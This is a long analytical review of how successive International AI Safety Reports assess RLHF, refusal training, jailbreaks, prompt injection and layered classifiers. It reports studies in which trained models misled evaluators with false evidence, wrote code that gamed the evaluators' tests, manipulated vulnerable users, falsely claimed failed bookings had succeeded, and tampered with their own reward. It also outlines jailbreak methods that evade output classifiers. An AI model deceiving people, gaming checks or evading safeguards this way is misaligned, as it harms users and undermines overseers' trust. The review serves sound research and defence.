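The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs. One used a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. The other used preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, writing 2.4 simple tests on average.

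The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience for the programming task. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
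|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. In the first case, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before, using their full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

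The trained reading model produced more believable false evidence and contradicted itself less when its answer was wrong. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of, even when it failed many of the full set. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but only the trained model's program got past the evaluators.

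In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct. Accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding a poor substitute for correctness rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

One objection is that the experiment made people easy to fool by giving them only three minutes to check a claim against a long passage. This is partly true, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators with different abilities might give different results. But they also point out that much of the feedback companies use comes from anonymous people who spend about a minute on each judgment. In the programming experiment, the reward was a rule that checked two tests. The result shows what happens when training uses a reward that imitates a rater's shortcut, so it is less direct evidence about training on actual ratings.

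More recent research suggests that the problem depends on how much people already know. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true and false claims. Both kinds of claim were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own view, but false claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. However, people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Raters who know a subject well may therefore resist false claims, but developers also need feedback on questions that few raters can answer.

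The 2025 Report describes the findings of Wen and colleagues accurately and limits them to especially challenging questions. It does not mention how small the models were or that the study covered only two kinds of task.

### Manipulation in simulated conversations

Some developers also want to train on user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot. This feedback is free and plentiful, but users may reward answers that please them now but harm them later.

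Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this. Their main model was Llama 3 8B, from Meta, which had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. The researchers used a training method that learns from single positive or negative ratings, and repeated it over several rounds in four settings:

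- In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes, such as drug use, when the user would reward it for doing so.
- When a booking failed, the model learned to claim that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the disadvantages.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the user's opinion.

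These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers also tested a case where only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

The obvious remedies did not work well. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

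The simulation made some of this easier than it would be in practice. The vulnerable users had background descriptions implying they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real users rarely say this about themselves. Williams and colleagues also call their advice setting unrealistic, because users in it had a good experience after choosing the harmful action. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

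The third study concerns reward tampering, where a model changes the system that calculates its reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on deliberately flawed rewards. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that these models went from simple behaviours such as sycophancy to tampering with their own reward. Wen and colleagues class *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as research on misbehaviour that the experimenters meant to produce, which makes it weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than their own experiment. The 2025 Report expresses a similar reservation by describing both this study and the one by Williams and colleagues as simulations. It adds that such strategies appear when the model has enough information about how to carry them out.

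### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, soon after the 2025 Report, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it released the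 model.

This supports Williams and colleagues' concern about user feedback, though OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can attribute the whole effect to the ratings. The failure was also milder than those Williams and colleagues simulated, and the flattery was so obvious that users complained within days. The errors that Wen and colleagues studied are harder to notice, and developers who check a few answers by hand may be fooled just as the raters were.

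### Using debate to help raters

One response to raters missing errors is scalable oversight, a set of methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks they couldn't check alone. The Interim Report called published research on it "highly preliminary". The 2025 Report gives more space to debate, a method in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that each copy will expose the other's mistakes, and that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one.

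Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer. Consultancy is a simplified version of the situation in RLHF, where a rater must assess an answer without hearing the case against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles everyday use, since a user often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

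Kenton and colleagues tested both methods on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did most of the arguing, and models of equal or lower ability stood in for human judges. Debate led to more accurate decisions than consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But this comparison favored debate, because the consultant was defending a wrong answer half the time.

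Comparing debate with a judge who answers without help is a harder test. Debate did better than the unaided judge on reading tasks where only the debaters could see the text, but it did not beat giving the judge the text. On the other tasks, which included mathematics and logic, debate had little or no advantage. When the consultant could choose its own answer, the judge was just as likely to accept a wrong choice as a right one. Judges accepted fewer wrong answers with debate.

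Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to win debates, using a version of direct preference optimisation and a specially trained GPT-4 Turbo as judge. On 433 reading questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters at an earlier stage of training. Training a consultant to be more persuasive produced no such gain. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much from the text, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

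Most of the improvement came from showing judges the cases for both answers. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 68% after hearing a single consultant, but they were right 75% of the time when they read both cases side by side, with neither side responding to the other. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that the rebuttals mattered, which isn't quite what supporters of debate expected.

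The 2025 Report overstates this evidence in one place, where it cites both papers as showing that models can become easier to supervise "when optimised to debate themselves". Only Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, but they state that they did not test debate as a training method. Elsewhere in the same section, the Report correctly credits the training result to Arnesen and colleagues alone, calls it preliminary and mentions the mixed results outside reading comprehension.

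### Why the Second Key Update sounds milder

The Second Key Update covers RLHF in one paragraph. It calls the method well-established, lists the flaws in human feedback, and describes improvements from 2025. Researchers looked for ways to correct misleading patterns in the feedback, built tools to help human or AI evaluators find errors, and released more data and training methods to the public. The paragraph does not mention that RLHF can make errors harder to spot, and it cites none of the three studies behind that finding.

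New evidence does not explain the omission. The *International AI Safety Report* does not claim that any of these improvements stops models from misleading people. One of the two papers it cites for error-finding tools, *FeedbackEval* (2025), tests how well language models repair code after receiving feedback, which is a different problem. The section's opening summary also makes a stronger claim than the text. According to the summary, improved techniques "correct biased human feedback", while in the text researchers have only "explored ways" to do so.

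The update's narrower scope is a better explanation. The update focused on recent changes, and its introduction leaves the challenges of overseeing advanced models to the First Key Update. A change of writers may also have contributed. Julian Michael, who co-wrote the paper on debate training, helped write the 2025 Report but neither of the two later publications on safeguards.

The 2026 Report supports this reading. Most of the same people wrote it only weeks later, and it repeats the warning. Bengio and colleagues call positive feedback a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour, and say that too much optimisation for approval can make models behave "deceptively or sycophantically". Their example of sycophancy is a model that praises a user's haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables.

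Even so, the 2026 Report is less pointed than its predecessor. It lists answers that are difficult to check among the problems with RLHF, but its example is a question about prescribing a blood thinner to an elderly patient, where checking the answer is hard because it takes medical knowledge. Wen and colleagues had found a more worrying problem, that training made wrong answers to the same questions harder to recognise.

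The 2026 Report also gives more attention to disagreement among raters, which better checking cannot remove. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a single reward, so if raters disagree about euthanasia, for example, the reward reflects the mix of people the developer hired. Developers can have the model decline such questions, aim for the middle of the range of opinion, or adapt to each user. The Report concludes that no system can suit everyone equally.

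Research since then gives little reason to think that developers can fix the rewards one flaw at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias shifts training pressure onto others. For example, a reward model that no longer favours long answers might still favour confident ones.

The International AI Safety Report has remained cautious in its judgment of methods that use AI to help raters. The 2025 Report stated that developers had not used scalable oversight to train general-purpose systems. The 2026 Report described such methods as having "limited reliability" and noted that the public does not know how much developers use them to train the most advanced models.

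## Refusal training and jailbreaks

Raters' preferences also teach a model when to refuse. Raters can, for example, prefer a refusal to instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak gets around that training. The series' broadest judgment on safeguards is about whether developers can stop models from doing plainly harmful things, and that judgment depends largely on how well refusals withstand jailbreaks.

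### How models learn to refuse

Developers start with a policy on which requests the model should refuse, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. People and other models write example requests, and developers pair each one with a refusal if it breaks the policy or a normal answer if it only sounds alarming. They train the model on these pairs, then refine its behaviour with RLHF, in which raters or an AI judge compare refusals with compliant answers. They also train the model on jailbreaks that testers have found, which is a form of adversarial training.

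Some safeguards against misuse change what a model can do, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data. Refusal training instead controls access to abilities the model keeps, a distinction drawn in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). If the control fails, the model still has the dangerous knowledge.

The best solution to RLHF's objective shows how strong the control can be. For a choice between refusing and complying, it gives these odds of a refusal after training:

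$$\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{comply})} = \frac{P_0(\text{refuse})}{P_0(\text{comply})}\times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

- *P*<sub>0</sub> is a probability before training, and *P* is the same probability afterwards.
- Δ*r* is the reward for refusing minus the reward for complying.
- *β* is again the drift penalty.

As an invented example, suppose a model would refuse a harmful request only 5% of the time before training, and *β* is 0.25. If refusing scores two points more than complying, the model refuses 99.4% of the time after training. Now suppose someone words the request oddly. The model is equally able to answer this version, but the reward model barely detects that it is harmful. Refusing then scores only 0.2 points more than complying, and training raises the refusal rate from 5% to just 10%.

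### Why refusals fail on unfamiliar requests

Refusal training directly covers the requests that appear in it. For any other request, the model has to extrapolate from the training examples. This often works, and models refuse many harmful requests that were not among those examples. But a model sees far fewer refusals than ordinary texts, so it may be able to answer a request well outside its safety training.

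Weak safeguards in rare languages are the clearest example of the gap between what a model learns and what its refusal training covers. A model can learn a rare language from ordinary text but see few examples of refusals in it. The Interim Report suggests that more multilingual data and oversight may help, and they probably would for the languages added.

The 2025 Report cites newer findings that systems which refuse harmful requests in a chat can still behave harmfully when they act as agents that use tools such as a web browser. One likely reason is that refusal examples mostly come from conversations, where the harm is in the text of the reply. But an agent may do harm through a series of steps that each look routine.

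### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every request would be immune to jailbreaks but useless, so every real model strikes a balance between answering some harmful requests and refusing some harmless ones. Training harder against the first error usually makes the second more common.

The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is harmful. The 2026 Report gives the example of a user who asks about the main weaknesses of national strategies against biological threats. A public health official and an attacker could both ask this in the same words. Without other information about the user, the model has to treat both requests the same way.

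Mistaken refusals can also far outnumber correct ones, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it refuses 990 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so 91% of its refusals are mistakes even though it makes the right choice 99% of the time.

*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), a guide for people who build AI systems, lists "too much refusal" as a problem alongside refusals that users can easily get around. Researchers have built tests for mistaken refusals, such as XSTest. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers proposed basing safety training on the model's output instead of the user's request. A model trained this way could answer the safe part of a borderline question and leave out dangerous details, though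 it would still have to judge which details are dangerous.

The *International AI Safety Report* says little about models refusing harmless requests, and none of its four sections on training and safeguards reports how often this happens. This makes trends across the series harder to interpret, because a falling rate of successful attacks could mean that models have become better at recognising harm or only that they refuse more requests overall.

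### The judgment on overtly harmful behaviour

| Edition | Can developers prevent plainly harmful behaviour? | How hard are attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | Methods "have not reliably prevented" even overtly harmful outputs | Users can get around safeguards "with relative ease" |
| 2025 Report | "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions" | It is "generally easy to find new jailbreaks" |
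| Second Key Update | Sophisticated attackers "routinely find ways to elicit harmful behaviours" | Prompt injection succeeds about half the time within ten attempts |
| 2026 Report | Developers "still cannot fully prevent" even well-known and overtly harmful actions | Attacks "have become more difficult" |

The judgment seems to become stronger between May 2024 and January 2025. The Interim Report's summary describes failures up to that point, while the 2025 Report's key information box makes a claim about what every existing method can do. The 2025 wording also refers to actions instead of outputs, which suits agents better.

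The main texts differ much less. The Interim Report had already said in its main text that developers "are not able to prevent" overtly harmful behaviours in all circumstances. It added that they could not even rule out one specific harmful behaviour in foreseeable situations, including attempted jailbreaks. The matching passage of the 2025 Report says more mildly that developers "have not always been able to prevent" such behaviours. Much of the apparent hardening therefore comes from the choice of which sentence to put up front.

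The 2025 Report added evidence on how quickly safeguards fail. Users found ways to undermine the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release, and researchers publicised a reliable jailbreak three weeks after the release. This supports the statement that new jailbreaks are easy to find, at least for people who look for them. But Bengio warns that it is unclear how widely jailbreaks lead to harmful behaviour outside research, so a high rate of successful attacks in tests does not show how much harm jailbreaks cause in practice.

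The 2026 Report changed "reliably" to "fully", which weakens the criticism. A safeguard that stops 99 out of 100 harmful requests has not fully prevented harm, but it may be reliable enough for some purposes. The report still uses "reliably" in its key information box, which states that safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts". But "in all contexts" also softens the criticism, because a safeguard could fail that standard and still work in most contexts. The report doesn't explain either change, and both may be unintentional.

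The executive summary reports a clearer change, stating that attacks "designed to elicit harmful outputs" have become more difficult. The main text is less encouraging. It says that developers have made progress but "attackers still succeed at a high rate", and supports this with a chart that measures prompt injection, which is a different failure from answering a harmful request.

### The ten-attempt figure

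The chart first appeared in the Second Key Update and was the series' first trend figure for attacks on safeguards. Each point shows the share of prompt injection attacks that succeeded within ten attempts against a model shortly after its release. According to the caption, the models were released from April 2024 to July 2025 and the rates come from AI developers. The rates fall over that period but are still around half at the end.

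The update described success rates as "declining over time" in its highlights but as "falling slightly" in its main text. Ten weeks later, the 2026 Report described them as falling and "relatively high", but omitted "slightly" and the figure of one half. The update's highlights also overstate the result by presenting it as how often sophisticated attackers can "bypass safeguards" in general.

The caption cites a public competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) by Zou, Lin and colleagues, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, also cites the competition. The competition ended on 6 April 2025, but the chart includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September, so their results almost certainly come from later tests. The Second Key Update does not state whether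 every model faced the same attacks. If they did not, part of the trend could reflect a change in the attacks.

#### The competition

The competition ran for a month on a platform belonging to Gray Swan AI, a security company. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people competed for prizes worth $171,800 by attacking AI agents in 44 simulated situations, with new targets each week. In one situation, an agent had access to the medical records of 100 patients, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's records. The agents ran on 22 models from eight companies, and competitors did not know which model they were attacking.

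An automated judge assessed each attempt immediately, and experts from the British and American government institutes could review disputed decisions. Competitors made about 1.8 million attempts and got an agent to break its rules in more than 62,000 of them, or roughly 3.4%. Every model failed repeatedly, and competitors achieved all 44 goals.

The competition counted two kinds of attack as prompt injection. In a direct attack, the competitor typed to the agent. In an indirect attack, the competitor hid instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page or a log file. Zou, Lin and colleagues calculated success rates per user session:

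| What the agent did wrong | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopted a forbidden objective | 7.0% | — |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Direct attacks produced prohibited content in 4.8% of sessions, and this is the closest match to an ordinary jailbreak. Indirect attacks led to prohibited actions more than seven times as often. A single success rate for prompt injection is therefore a poor guide to how often a model answers harmful requests.

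The difference makes sense because refusal training teaches a model to recognise and decline harmful requests, which is what it should do when a user attempts a jailbreak. In an indirect prompt injection, the user may be innocent and the instruction may look harmless. Forwarding a file, for example, is fine if the user asked for it but a serious breach if the instruction came from a stranger's web page. The model has to track whose instructions it is following, and it doesn't learn this from being trained to recognise dangerous topics.

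#### Doubts about the trend

The update's highlights present the falling success rates as a sign that training methods have improved, but Zou, Lin and colleagues compared models from the competition by release date and found that progress in robustness "remains limited". More capable models were not consistently harder to attack. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust, and longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally and o3-mini hardly at all.

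These findings don't rule out a decline among later models, which the competition did not include. But the chart mixes companies, and Anthropic's models resisted attacks best in the competition, so a downward slope could partly reflect which companies released models late in the period. A comparison of successive models from one company, using the same attacks, would be stronger evidence of progress.

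### From ten attempts to one

A success rate of 50% within ten attempts sounds like a coin toss, but each attempt may be much less likely to succeed. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and none affects the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

$$P_{10} = 1-(1-p)^{10}$$

If a model resists about 93% of individual attempts, someone who makes ten independent attempts still has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate per attempt that produces this 50% chance is *p* = 1 − 0.5<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 6.7%.

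Improvements also look smaller when measured over ten attempts. If a developer halves the success rate per attempt, to about 3.3%, an attacker still succeeds 29% of the time with ten attempts and about 97% of the time with 100. To bring the ten-attempt rate down to 5%, the developer would have to cut the per-attempt rate to about 0.5%, a thirteenth of its original level. A small decline in the chart may therefore reflect a larger improvement per attempt, but protection against a persistent attacker remains weak.

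This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Three hypothetical cases show how much the assumption matters. In the first, attempts are independent. In the second, every attempt succeeds against half of the targets and none succeeds against the rest. In the third, the attacker learns, so the chance of success is 1.2% on the first attempt and rises by 1.2 percentage points with each further attempt.

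| | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 6.7% | 50% | 75% |
| Half of targets always give way | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Attacker learns | 1.2% | 50% | 94% |

All three would appear at the same height on the chart, but they call for different responses. Limiting the number of attempts would help a lot against an attacker who learns from earlier attempts, but it would not protect a target that fails on the first one.

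Attempts in the competition depended on each other in several ways. Competitors received immediate feedback and could refine an attack that had nearly worked. Attacks that worked on one model could also be reused on others, especially if they had beaten the more robust models. One attack, with minor changes, succeeded on 58% of the tested goals against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% against Llama 3.3 70B.

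Zou, Lin and colleagues also selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single query got models to break the rules for 20% to 60% of the goals, depending on the model, and ten queries brought most models close to 100%. Ten independent attempts, each with the competition's overall success rate of 3.4%, would produce at least one success only about 30% of the time, so a result for ten attempts is hard to interpret without knowing who chose the attacks.

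Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. A developer who notices a series of failed attacks can block the account or update the system. In one study that the 2025 Report cites, a system stopped more than 95% of attacks after exposure to one example of the same kind. A test that allows ten attempts without any response from the developer does not measure this benefit.

### Expert time as a measure of difficulty

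The time a skilled person needs to defeat a safeguard is a more direct measure of difficulty than the prompt injection chart. It is also better evidence for the 2026 Report's summary, because it can be measured specifically for attacks that seek harmful answers.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* cites 2024 tests by the American and British government institutes as showing that models were "highly vulnerable to jailbreaks", and adds that some published methods worked on many public models. The clearest improvement since then is in safeguards against biological misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found that the time its experts needed to get past them rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

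This comparison covers two models and one closely guarded subject, so it doesn't show that harmful answers on other subjects have become equally hard to obtain. It also doesn't separate the effect of refusal training from that of the filters and monitoring around it. "More difficult" is a fair description of the result, but the experts still got past every system, so it is also fair to say that developers cannot fully prevent harmful behaviour.

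Hours of expert work also can't be compared with the delays in the 2025 Report. The three weeks before researchers publicised a jailbreak for o1 are calendar time, which may include a few hours of work or several hundred, as well as time spent writing up the result.

Even an accurate measure of expert time shows only how long it takes to discover a jailbreak. Needing seven hours would deter most casual users but not a well-funded group. Once someone publishes a working method, others can copy it in minutes, and it keeps working until the developer notices and responds.

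## Filters, monitors and layered safeguards

Developers can also put safeguards around a model without changing the model itself. These safeguards check what users send and what the model produces, and some can stop an action before it takes effect. They can still catch a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals.

### How the safeguards work

A classifier is a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless. An input classifier checks a request before the main model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer. Each scores the text, and the system blocks anything above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests.

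Other monitors read the main model's internal states. The simplest is a linear probe, which turns the numbers in such a state into a probability that the text is harmful:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_t+b)}}$$

- *h<sub>t</sub>* is the internal state when the model processes token *t*.
- *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in that state, and *b* is a constant. Training on labelled examples sets both.

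A probe takes almost no extra compute to run because the main model has already computed *h<sub>t</sub>*. A classifier has to process the conversation again with its own model.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can check this text for signs of a harmful plan, sometimes before the model acts.

The Second Key Update reported that some developers now require users to confirm an AI agent's plan before the agent acts. This can catch a misunderstanding or a plan that a prompt injection has altered, but it can't stop a user who wants to cause harm. It also relies on the user's attention, and both the 2025 Report and the 2026 Report warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves.

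### What the editions concluded

| Edition | Filters and monitors | Layers of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | "additional but generally imperfect layers of protection" | Several independent layers "may be advisable" |
| 2025 Report | "moderately skilled users can often circumvent these safeguards" | Several layers "create stronger protection" |
| Second Key Update | Can prevent many potential harms, but have "substantial limitations" | "Developers are adopting" the strategy |
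| 2026 Report | "often effective", but imperfect, especially against attacks | "may be needed to prevent certain harmful outcomes" |

The 2025 Report seems to be the harshest of the four, but its remark about moderately skilled users reuses a phrase from the Interim Report, where it described ways of detecting and watermarking AI-generated content. The 2025 Report applied the phrase to monitoring tools in general, in a key information box that cites no study for it. The box presents the remark as a finding, but the body of the section does not support it. The body describes monitoring and intervention techniques as "easy, simple, and effective" in typical use, and lists how easily people can get around them among the main evidence gaps.

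The February 2026 International AI Safety Report separates accidents from attacks more clearly than before. It says that monitors and filters can prevent many kinds of unintentional harm but are weaker against attacks optimised to make them fail. Its summary table goes further and calls content filters "a very effective way" to reduce both accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks. Since January 2025, the report's judgment of these safeguards has become less critical for accidents but has stayed hedged for deliberate attacks.

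The reports' assessment of human oversight has changed less. The Interim Report described it as essential for high-stakes decisions but useful only in certain situations, because many decisions happen too fast for people to review and some reviewers lack the knowledge to judge them. The later full editions largely repeat this assessment and add another limitation, automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

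The recommendation to use several layers of safeguards, known as defence in depth, dates back to the first report in the series. The Interim Report argued that no single method could guarantee safety and that other industries manage technological risks by layering protections. The approach is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. The Second Key Update shows four slices: training, safeguards in the product, monitoring after release (including watermarks), and societal resilience.

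The update's first highlight was that developers were adopting layered safeguards. A company can add a layer because it works, but also because a policy requires it or because a new model is more dangerous than the last, so adoption doesn't show that layers work. The update's main text says that monitoring and intervention can prevent many potential harms, and cites three works. Judging by their titles, one is about whether a "Bayesian oracle" could prevent harm from an agent, and another sketches a safety case. The third is a large practical test of classifiers.

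### Constitutional Classifiers

That test comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of harmful questions in a subject. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions in a row, so a jailbreak that works only once or twice would help much less.

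The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers in every category. The researchers created more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. When a new threat appears, a developer can edit the constitution and generate new training data.

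Chatbots display an answer while still writing it, so a classifier that waited for the end would act too late. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the output classifier to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the prediction passes the threshold, the answer stops there.

Researchers tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and needed one method that worked on all of them. The researchers estimated that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unprotected model's, nobody got answers to more than six.

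The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers built a lighter version and tested it with automated attacks. The lighter version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. These acceptable overheads therefore don't apply to the prototype, which produced the impressive result in the human test.

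*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) revisited this design a year later and found two ways around it. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through a harmless text, such as a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In the other, the attacker has the model replace sensitive words with innocent ones, so that an output classifier that reads only the answer doesn't flag it. The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request.

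They then reduced the computing cost by using two stages. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one, which decides what to block. False alarms from the small classifier are tolerable because they only lead to a second check. Paid attackers tested each system with eight questions. In the table, an attack counts as successful if it got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Computing costs are relative to the original design.

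| System | Successful attacks | Attempts | Successes per million attempts | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | about 0.3 |

The success rate halved, but the counts are small. At the original rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four successes, and chance would give two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The combined results for the two newer systems provide stronger evidence of a decline, with seven successes where the original rate predicts about 15. However, the rewards and questions changed for the two-stage test, and attempts by the same person are not independent.

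The final version added linear probes. A probe screens all traffic, and a probe and a classifier together examine what it flags. This system needed less than a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier used. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions.

The 2025 Report warned that layered safeguards bring costs and delays, and these results answer part of that worry. The safeguards' robustness is harder to judge, because Anthropic built the systems and ran the tests, and the paid attackers may not have been the strongest available. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The tests also concern weapons,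 where a rule can separate most harmful requests from ordinary ones. A constitution would be harder to write for computer security, because attackers and defenders often ask the same questions.

### Rapid Response

A developer who can't stop every new attack can still try to keep successful ones from working again. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works. They assumed that a developer discovers a successful jailbreak only when reviewing past conversations. A language model then writes many similar attacks, a step they call proliferation, and the developer uses these to update the defences.

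The researchers took six kinds of jailbreak, generated 1,000 imitations of each, and compared five defences on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One defence searched requests for telltale patterns of characters, and another added a protective instruction to each request. Retraining an input classifier on the imitations worked best. After one example of each kind of jailbreak, it cut the success rate of further attacks of those kinds by 99.6% on average. It cut the success rate of variants it had not seen, such as the same trick in a different code, by 93.6%, and refusals of harmless requests hardly rose.

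The pattern-matching defence did almost as well as the retrained classifier on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones. The variants matter because a real attacker who finds a method blocked will alter it.

The 2025 Report's figure of more than 95% success after a single example comes from this study. Julian Michael co-wrote the study and was also one of the Report's writers. The figure is fair as Bengio words it, for attacks of the same kind, but it leaves out the weaker result for variants. The Report also says the method depends on detecting attacks "quickly at run-time", while Peng and colleagues assumed that attacks are detected after the user has the answer.

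The first attack therefore succeeds. How much this matters depends on how much help the attacker needs. Someone who needs a single dangerous answer already has it by the time the developer responds, but someone who needs help over several weeks may lose access partway through. The experiment also assumed that the developer detects the jailbreak, because otherwise the developer has no example to imitate.

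Constitutional Classifiers make a first successful jailbreak rarer, and Rapid Response limits how long it remains useful, so the two complement each other. They are not independent evidence, though, because Alwin Peng, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma worked on *Rapid Response* and on both classifier papers.

### The biological precautions of 2025

The clearest change in company practice came in 2025, when Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported extra security, controls and monitoring when their tests could not rule out biological misuse. The Second Key Update cites documents covering Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5.

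The companies had committed to something like this in advance. Their published safety frameworks contain what the 2026 Report calls if-then commitments, under which a company will add certain protections if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. In these cases, the companies acted before they had established that a model had the ability. This is a cautious way to apply the rule, because an inconclusive test counts in favour of more protection.

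The episode shows that models had become more capable and that three companies responded. It doesn't show that the protections worked, since the companies would have had the same reason to add mediocre ones. Evidence of effectiveness has to come from attacks on the finished systems. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found that the time its experts needed to get past biological safeguards rose from minutes to hours. Bengio and colleagues also note that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model, and that outsiders have done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks.

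### When layers fail together

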